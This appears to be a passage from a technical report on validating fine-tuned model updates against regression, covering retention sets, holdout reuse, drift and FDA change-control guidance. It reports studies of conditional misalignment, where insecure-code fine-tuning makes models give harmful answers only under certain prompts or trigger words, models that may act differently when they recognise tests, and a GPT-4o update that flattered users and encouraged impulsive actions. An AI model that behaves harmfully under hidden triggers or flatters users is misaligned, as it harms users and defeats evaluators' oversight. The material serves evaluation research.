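To prevent this, they added one word from another category, with 20 positions and the original colours. The model got that word right but usually failed on other words from the same category. It had fitted the example without keeping the rule, so checking agreement on that word alone would have shown perfect retention.

With five words from one category, the results depended on which category it was:

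- One random string was enough to recover much of the accuracy on other random strings.
- Objects, foods, actions and animals needed more words, but the improvement then spread to categories with no examples at all.
- Negative emotions improved slowly even with more words, and the improvement rarely spread.

Negative emotions are the category most similar to the one that changed, and random strings are the least similar. Protection therefore depends both on how close the examples are to the behaviour they protect and on how easily the model can separate the old behaviour from the new. A model that has just learned a new rule for "happy" needs many examples to learn that "sad" still follows the old one. This agrees with the finding that learning new facts does the most damage to similar old facts.

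The comparison with random strings is flawed because the strings had followed a different colour rule from the other categories since the start, which may have made them easier to separate. The result for negative emotions does not have this problem, because negative emotions began with the same rule as objects, foods, actions and animals.

Similarity also depends on more than subject matter. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that harmful behaviour spreads more readily between prompts with a similar functional structure, and to prompts that leave more room for a coherent harmful answer. A medical question that asks for advice may be closer in functional structure to a legal question that asks for advice than to another medical question.

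### Damage that appears in only one mode

A validation set can cover every subject and still miss damage that depends on the form of the request or the instructions around it. For example, researchers in 2026 fine-tuned language models on answers that other models had written to ordinary chat questions. The trained models mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions and following instructions, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning, and a validation set of short questions would have missed most of that loss.

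They then tested whether the loss depended on context by varying the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. In half of the training examples, the system prompt named "mode A" and the answers were the model's own earlier ones. In the other half, it named "mode B" and the answers came from another model. After training, the model reasoned as well as before in mode A but worse in mode B. Developers who recorded and compared outputs only in mode A would have concluded that the model's reasoning had not declined.

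These models were trained with small adapters. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, two Qwen models still showed the separation, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters got worse in both modes.

The researchers concluded that the models had adopted another model's style of reasoning and reasoned poorly in it. A small amount of training on a model's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of its mathematical ability. The chat questions had nothing to do with the test problems, but the answers brought back the style the model needed for mathematics.

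The same kind of dependence can hide harmful behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat questions paired with GPT-4.1's own answers, which are what a developer would store to preserve the model's behaviour. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model everyday questions, with and without a system prompt that told it to format its reply as Python code.

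Without the system prompt, fewer than 2.1% of answers were harmful in every training mixture with up to 90% insecure code. With the prompt, 31.2% were harmful when insecure code made up 20% of the training data, and 43.3% when it made up 90%. For GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code, the rates were below 0.4% without the prompt and 22.3% with it.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. After training, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

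Further training on good examples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat examples, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. Such differences between prompts make low average rates harder to interpret. Kaczér and colleagues measured the effect of mixed-in examples with eight everyday questions in three formats each, which is too few to rule out harmful answers triggered by other prompts.

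### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it a few days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users may rate agreeable answers more highly.

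OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before release, but none of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it. The release finished on Friday, 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

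More prompts of the same kinds would not have helped, because the evaluations did not test the behaviour that changed. The trial with users had far more representative inputs, since they came from real use, but the company measured whether people liked the answers, and sycophantic answers are often popular. Developers need both representative inputs and a measure that would detect the change.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention training on recorded outputs, so the case is evidence only about evaluation. Comparing the two versions' answers could have revealed a large change on prompts in which people sought approval, if the set included such prompts. Someone would still have had to read the answers to see that the change was for the worse.

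OpenAI also writes that people were seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT more than it had seen a year earlier. A set of prompts that represented use in early 2024 would have given too little weight to the conversations where sycophancy does the most harm.

### Building a more representative set

#### Sampling from real use

The most direct remedy is to draw the validation inputs from recent conversations with the previous model. These conversations already contain its answers, so developers need to run the model again only if they want its probabilities.

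In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well such conversations predict later behaviour. They took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models, cut them off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates observed after release.

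When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For prohibited content, the only area where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused earlier failures. Many rates barely moved, so predicting no change was a strong baseline. For the GPT-5.4 release, the method was closer than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

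In the same study, the shift from older to newer conversations would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5 for GPT-5.4. This factor is an observed counterpart to M. It is fairly mild, but it comes from successive versions of one product. Williams and colleagues caution that the result does not extend to a model with substantially new abilities or tools, which people may use in ways not found in earlier conversations.

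The largest error was a factor of 21, for cases where the model used a web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched for something. This error came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Developers therefore need to reproduce the real product's system prompts and tools as well as the users' messages.

Recent conversations probably make a better validation set than a long history, since rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. Even a very large sample can have gaps. The one used to measure these rates left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

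Developers without access to such records can use public conversations, but the predictions are somewhat less accurate. Predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Real conversations are also less likely than artificial prompts to look like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs on standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

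#### Reporting by group

Developers who report disagreement separately for each kind of input can recalculate the overall rate whenever the mix of inputs changes. In the medical example, they could have predicted the rise to 10% from "50% on medical questions, 0% on others", but not from "0.5% overall".

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers in a group have changed, developers need about 300 examples from that group, with no changed answers among them. For 50 groups, that is 15,000 examples. To be 95% confident about all 50 groups at once, they need about 690 examples per group, or roughly 34,000 in total.

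The experiments above suggest grouping validation examples not only by subject, the obvious choice, but also by system prompt, answer format, answer length and the amount of reasoning needed. Averages can mislead even within a group. In the experiments with insecure code, the average rate of harmful answers rose steadily as the share of insecure code increased, but the rate on some questions rose and then fell. Grouping also works only for differences that somebody has thought of, and few developers would have made a separate group for fishing trips.

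#### Adding inputs close to the new data

An update does the most damage to behaviour that resembles the new material, so developers should add more inputs that resemble it than a random sample would contain. The retailer that extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days could add requests made just before day 31 and just after day 60. These look almost the same as the requests whose answers must change, but their old answers are still correct. Developers need several different examples because the colour experiment shows that a model can fit one example without fitting similar ones.

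If the new data have a distinctive form, ordinary questions in that form are also worth adding to the validation set. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model on code could record the previous model's replies to everyday questions that ask for an answer written as code. This suggestion follows from the results on conditional misalignment, but Dubiński and colleagues used such prompts to detect the problem, not to prevent it.

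Adding borderline requests to the validation set can make the average disagreement between the previous and adapted models unrepresentative of real use. Suppose borderline requests are 2% of real use but 20% of the validation set, and the models disagree on 10% of them and on 0.5% of other requests. The models then disagree on 2.4% of the validation set, but on only about 0.7% of requests in real use.

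#### Rare, high-stakes cases

Some important conversations are too rare for a random sample to include enough of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five of the former and one of the latter. Collecting 300 of the latter would require sampling about 3 million messages.

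Automatic detectors can search for such messages, but most of the messages they flag will be false positives. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other messages. Among a million messages with 100 real cases, it flags 90 real ones and about 10,000 others, so people have to check the results.

OpenAI builds sets of more than 1,000 conversations for each subject, chosen because they are likely to cause failures. Scores on these sets can show whether one version handles hard cases better than another, but they don't measure how often either fails in ordinary use.

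The previous model's answers may also be a poor standard in these cases. On the difficult mental health conversations, an earlier version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's criteria 27% of the time, and its successor met them 92% of the time. Training on the earlier version's answers would have preserved its failures. Developers should have experts review the recorded outputs for these conversations and replace the bad ones, though experts will not always agree. Clinicians who rated such answers for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

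A limited sample can help forecast risks in a larger set of questions. Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the worst risk among 90,000 from the same source, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A trial with real users can partly provide a sample that matches later use, but it can't account for later changes in what people ask.

#### Monitoring after release

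After release, developers can compare the inputs the model receives with the validation set and look for kinds that have become much more common or that the set lacks. They can run the previous model on a sample of those inputs and measure how much its outputs differ from the adapted model's. Williams and colleagues repeat their pre-release measurements on real conversations after each release, which shows how far off the predictions were and for which kinds of behaviour.

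Monitoring finds problems only after users have encountered them, and only if the developers measure the right thing. A rise in positive ratings, for example, would not have exposed the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Very rare failures may go undetected for a long time.

Developers should therefore keep the previous model ready to return to service, even though the basic procedure allows them to delete it after recording its outputs.

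## Can the same validation set serve for update after update?

Even a validation set that represents later use well becomes less reliable over a series of updates. Each time developers choose a model by its score on the set, they favour models that happen to suit those particular items. Fresh data solves this problem, but small permitted losses can still add up if developers compare each version only with the one before it. Comparing each version with a fixed reference model limits this drift, but doesn't solve the problem of reusing the set.

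### How repeated choices inflate a score

Suppose developers test 1,000 candidate models on a validation set of 1,000 items. Each model is right on 90% of inputs in later use, and the models make their errors independently. Their validation scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The highest score is typically a little over three standard deviations above the average, so the top-scoring model appears to be about 93% accurate, even though it is right on only 90% of new inputs.

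The best of only 10 candidates would look about 1.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 validation items, the best of 1,000 candidates would look about 1 point better than it is. Real candidates usually start from the same previous model and share many errors, so the overestimate is smaller.

Widening the margin of error to cover all the candidate models works only if developers list them before looking at the validation set. It fails when one result influences which model they test next, as happens when each update builds on the last. Cotter and colleagues' two-dataset method limits the validation set's influence within one update, but not across a series of updates.

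Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how large the error can become. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and assigned labels at random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used half the examples as a training set and kept the other half as a holdout set for checking results. They kept only attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign on both sets. They then built a classifier that predicted the label by a vote among the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest correlations on the training set.

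This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set but about 50% on fresh data. A typical attribute among the 500 would score only about 50.6% on the holdout set by itself, but the researchers had picked attributes that all did slightly better than chance on that set, and their small advantages added up. Developers who keep every small change that raises the validation score can inflate it in the same way.

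### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout, which gives developers limited access to the holdout set. Developers can use the training set freely. When they want to know an average, such as the share of items a model gets right, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the average on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average. Developers learn only that the two are close.
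3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single item. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, and its reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the procedure still found a good classifier.

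The program guarantees, with confidence 1 − β, that every answer is within a tolerance τ of the truth, provided that fewer than B questions reveal overfitting to the training set. For m questions, the number of holdout examples required grows in proportion to

ln(m/β)/τ² × the smaller of B and √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))

Developers can ask a very large number of questions, m, because m appears only inside a logarithm. The number of those questions that reveal overfitting matters far more, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) puts its limit at roughly the square of the number of holdout examples.

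The guarantee requires a very large validation set, even for problems of ordinary size. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the full formula requires about 69 million examples. If developers fixed the same 1,000 questions in advance, about 2,100 examples would be enough. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in the proof for direct use, and their experiment used weaker settings that the theorem doesn't cover.

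Thresholdout may also be a poor fit for retention. The updated model often agrees with the previous one more on the recorded inputs than on new ones, so queries about agreement could use up Thresholdout's budget quickly.

One way to reuse a validation set is to tell developers only whether each model passed. Dwork and colleagues prove that short answers limit overfitting because they reveal little about the data. Before the tenth test, developers have seen one of at most 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of passes and failures. Counting every possible sequence over the ten tests, they could submit at most 1,023 different models. With 10,000 validation items, allowing for 1,023 models instead of one raises the error margin given by Hoeffding's inequality from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. This margin holds however developers respond to each result, as long as they learn nothing else about the set.

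### How small changes add up

Suppose developers accept an update if it loses no more than one point of accuracy from the previous version. After ten updates, a model that began at 90% could be at 80%, even though every update passed. Disagreement accumulates in the same way. If each version labels 1% of inputs differently from the one before, the tenth update can differ from the original on up to 10%.

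KL divergence can grow even faster. Suppose a mail filter gives a message a 0.80 probability of being spam, and each of ten updates lowers this by 0.04. No single step has a divergence above 0.005, but the divergence from the original to the final version is about 0.33, roughly nine times the sum of the steps. The probability is now 0.40, so the filter no longer labels the message as spam.

Changing the teacher at every update allows this kind of drift in training too, as happened when Li and Hoiem added tasks in sequence.

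Comparing every version with the original prevents a slow decline below the original's level but doesn't protect later improvements. If a model has improved from 80% to 90%, an update that drops it to 79% is still within one point of the original. The original's outputs also become outdated as policies and facts change. Comparing only with the latest version protects recent improvements from a sudden loss but not from a gradual one.

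Developers can avoid both problems by comparing each update with the original, the latest version and the best version so far. They will then reject more updates, including some good ones, because every comparison can fail by chance. For classifiers, developers can easily store each version's outputs on the same inputs.

Training and testing can also use different references. Training on the latest approved version's outputs passes on its improvements, while testing against older versions shows whether anything has been lost over successive updates.

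### Keeping the old model in service

Another way to reduce negative flips is to run the old and new models together. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) calls this Accumulated Model Combination. In the simplest version, the system uses the new model's answer if that model is more confident than the old one, and the old model's answer otherwise.

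This rule is always right when both models are, so it never has more negative flips than the new model alone. Its accuracy is also provably at least as high as the new model's if both models and the combined system are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

A stricter rule also requires the new model to have had higher average confidence in its answer during training. A third version trains a small network on the validation set to combine the two models' outputs, with a penalty for departing from the old model's probabilities. The table gives negative flips as a share of all test items, with accuracy in brackets.

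| | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Faces (FairFace) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 6.4% (82.4%) | 12.5% (54.5%) | 6.4% (84.3%) |
| Distillation from the old model | 4.4% (83.4%) | 7.2% (54.9%) | 5.0% (84.4%) |
| Groups of up to seven models, old and new | 2.2% (86.9%) | 5.5% (59.8%) | 3.2% (86.1%) |
| Combination, stricter confidence rule | 2.0% (83.9%) | 5.1% (55.1%) | 2.2% (84.4%) |
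| Combination, trained network | 0.6% (82.5%) | 2.6% (54.5%) | 2.0% (84.4%) |

The trained network had the fewest negative flips on all three datasets, but on photographs and faces it was less accurate than the stricter confidence rule.

Running two models doubles the computation needed for each prediction. Adam and colleagues tested only a single update, with old and new data from the same distribution. Over many updates, keeping only the two most recent models would allow drift again, while keeping every version would add computation to each prediction with every update.

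The confidence rules also work badly after a policy change. If the retailer's old model assigns 0.90 confidence to "refuse" for a return on day 45 and the new model assigns 0.80 to "approve", the system follows the old model and refuses the request.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Medical regulators already knew about accumulated drift from drug trials. A new drug can be approved if it is "non-inferior", meaning no more than a set margin worse than an existing drug. If each new drug is compared with the last one approved, treatments can gradually get worse, which researchers call bio-creep.

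Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the software identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved.

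In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two measures switched places with each update. Any two updates in a row therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A manufacturer could propose changes like these in good faith, for example to make its software cheaper or simpler. In a second simulation, proposed versions improved at first and then alternately got worse and better. In a third, each proposal was 4 points better than the last approved version on both measures.

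The table gives sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity was almost the same.

| Approval policy | Gradual decline, at the end | Rise and fall, at the end | Large improvements, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Accept every update | – | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
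| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Comparing only with the latest version allowed bio-creep of about 7 points in the first simulation. Feng and colleagues used newly collected data for the tests, so reusing validation data did not cause this loss. Comparing only with the original worked well in the first simulation, but in the second it approved many versions that were worse than their predecessors.

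Comparing with every approved version did well in both. This policy also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any period of 15 rounds, which required stricter tests. It approved the large improvements more slowly but reached about the same level by the end. A variant that relaxed the limit after proven improvements was only slightly faster.

Even the strictest policy failed when the ranking of versions kept changing, with an average sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier guarantees require data from the same distribution throughout, and looks for approval methods that work when patients or practices change. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy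 in between.

### What US regulators ask for

Test data for medical software are expensive to collect, so manufacturers want to reuse them. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an experiment that repeatedly retrained five kinds of model and tested them on the same small dataset each time. The scores rose well above the models' true performance. Thresholdout, a method for reusing test data, reduced this overestimate but made the scores more uncertain.

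A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with its software. The plan describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them, so it can make them without a new application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, first finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have to follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

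In the December 2024 text, the FDA makes these recommendations:

- Manufacturers should keep test data separate from the data they use to train and tune the model, and prevent access to them during development.
- If they plan to use test data more than once, they should explain how they will avoid learning too much about the data and the results.
- They should explain how newer data will add to or replace older data, so that tests reflect current patients and standards of care.
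- They should compare each modified version with both the original and the last modified version, using criteria set in advance.
- They should check that the change has not damaged other parts of the device's performance, and assess the combined effect of all planned changes.
- If a change fails its criteria, they should record the failure and not release the change. They may test again if they find that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

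The agency also asks how manufacturers will monitor performance after release and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. In one of its examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms. Sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's, which prevents a series of updates from gradually reducing it beyond that margin.

Comparing each update with both the original and the previous version limits bio-creep, but performance can still decline gradually from that of a much better version to the original's level. The guidance allows further comparisons, so a manufacturer could also compare each update with the best earlier version.

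RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that a study of such plans from 2023 to 2025 found most makers of AI-enabled devices were not using them.

### An arrangement for repeated updates

The retailer could divide 25,000 refund requests into three sets:

| Set | Requests | Use | When to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention set | 10,000 | Training on recorded outputs | At each update, remove outdated outputs and add recent requests |
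| Choice set | 5,000 | Choosing the penalty weight, training length and final candidate | Replace a third at each update |
| Sealed set | 10,000 | Testing one final candidate per update | After ten tests, or earlier if customers' requests change substantially |

The developers can also use the new third of the choice set to check whether the rest is still useful. If the chosen model does clearly better on the old items than on the new ones, they should replace all the old items. Fresh requests help whether the difference comes from reuse or from a change in what customers ask.

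Someone outside the development team should keep the sealed set and report only "pass" or "fail". A candidate could pass if it has at most 1% negative flips relative to the latest version, and at most 2% relative to both the original and the best earlier version. The 2% limits prevent ten updates that each lose 1% from adding up to a 10% loss.

With 10,000 independent requests that represent later use, a pass would mean that the true rates are at most about 1.5% and 2.7%. These limits hold with 95% confidence overall across ten tests of three comparisons each. For a single comparison in a single test, they would be about 1.2% and 2.2%, so reusing the set raises the limits fairly little if each test reports only pass or fail.

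A second attempt after a failure counts as another of the ten tests. If the developers read the failed requests to find the cause, the set is no longer sealed, and they need a new one before the next test. They can move the old requests into the choice set and later into the retention set, but never in the other direction.

When a policy changes, whoever keeps the sealed set should relabel the affected requests so that corrections the new policy requires don't count as negative flips. Developers should replace the original model as the reference only after people have reviewed a broad sample of the newer model's answers. If they replaced it automatically every few updates, drift could start again from each new reference.
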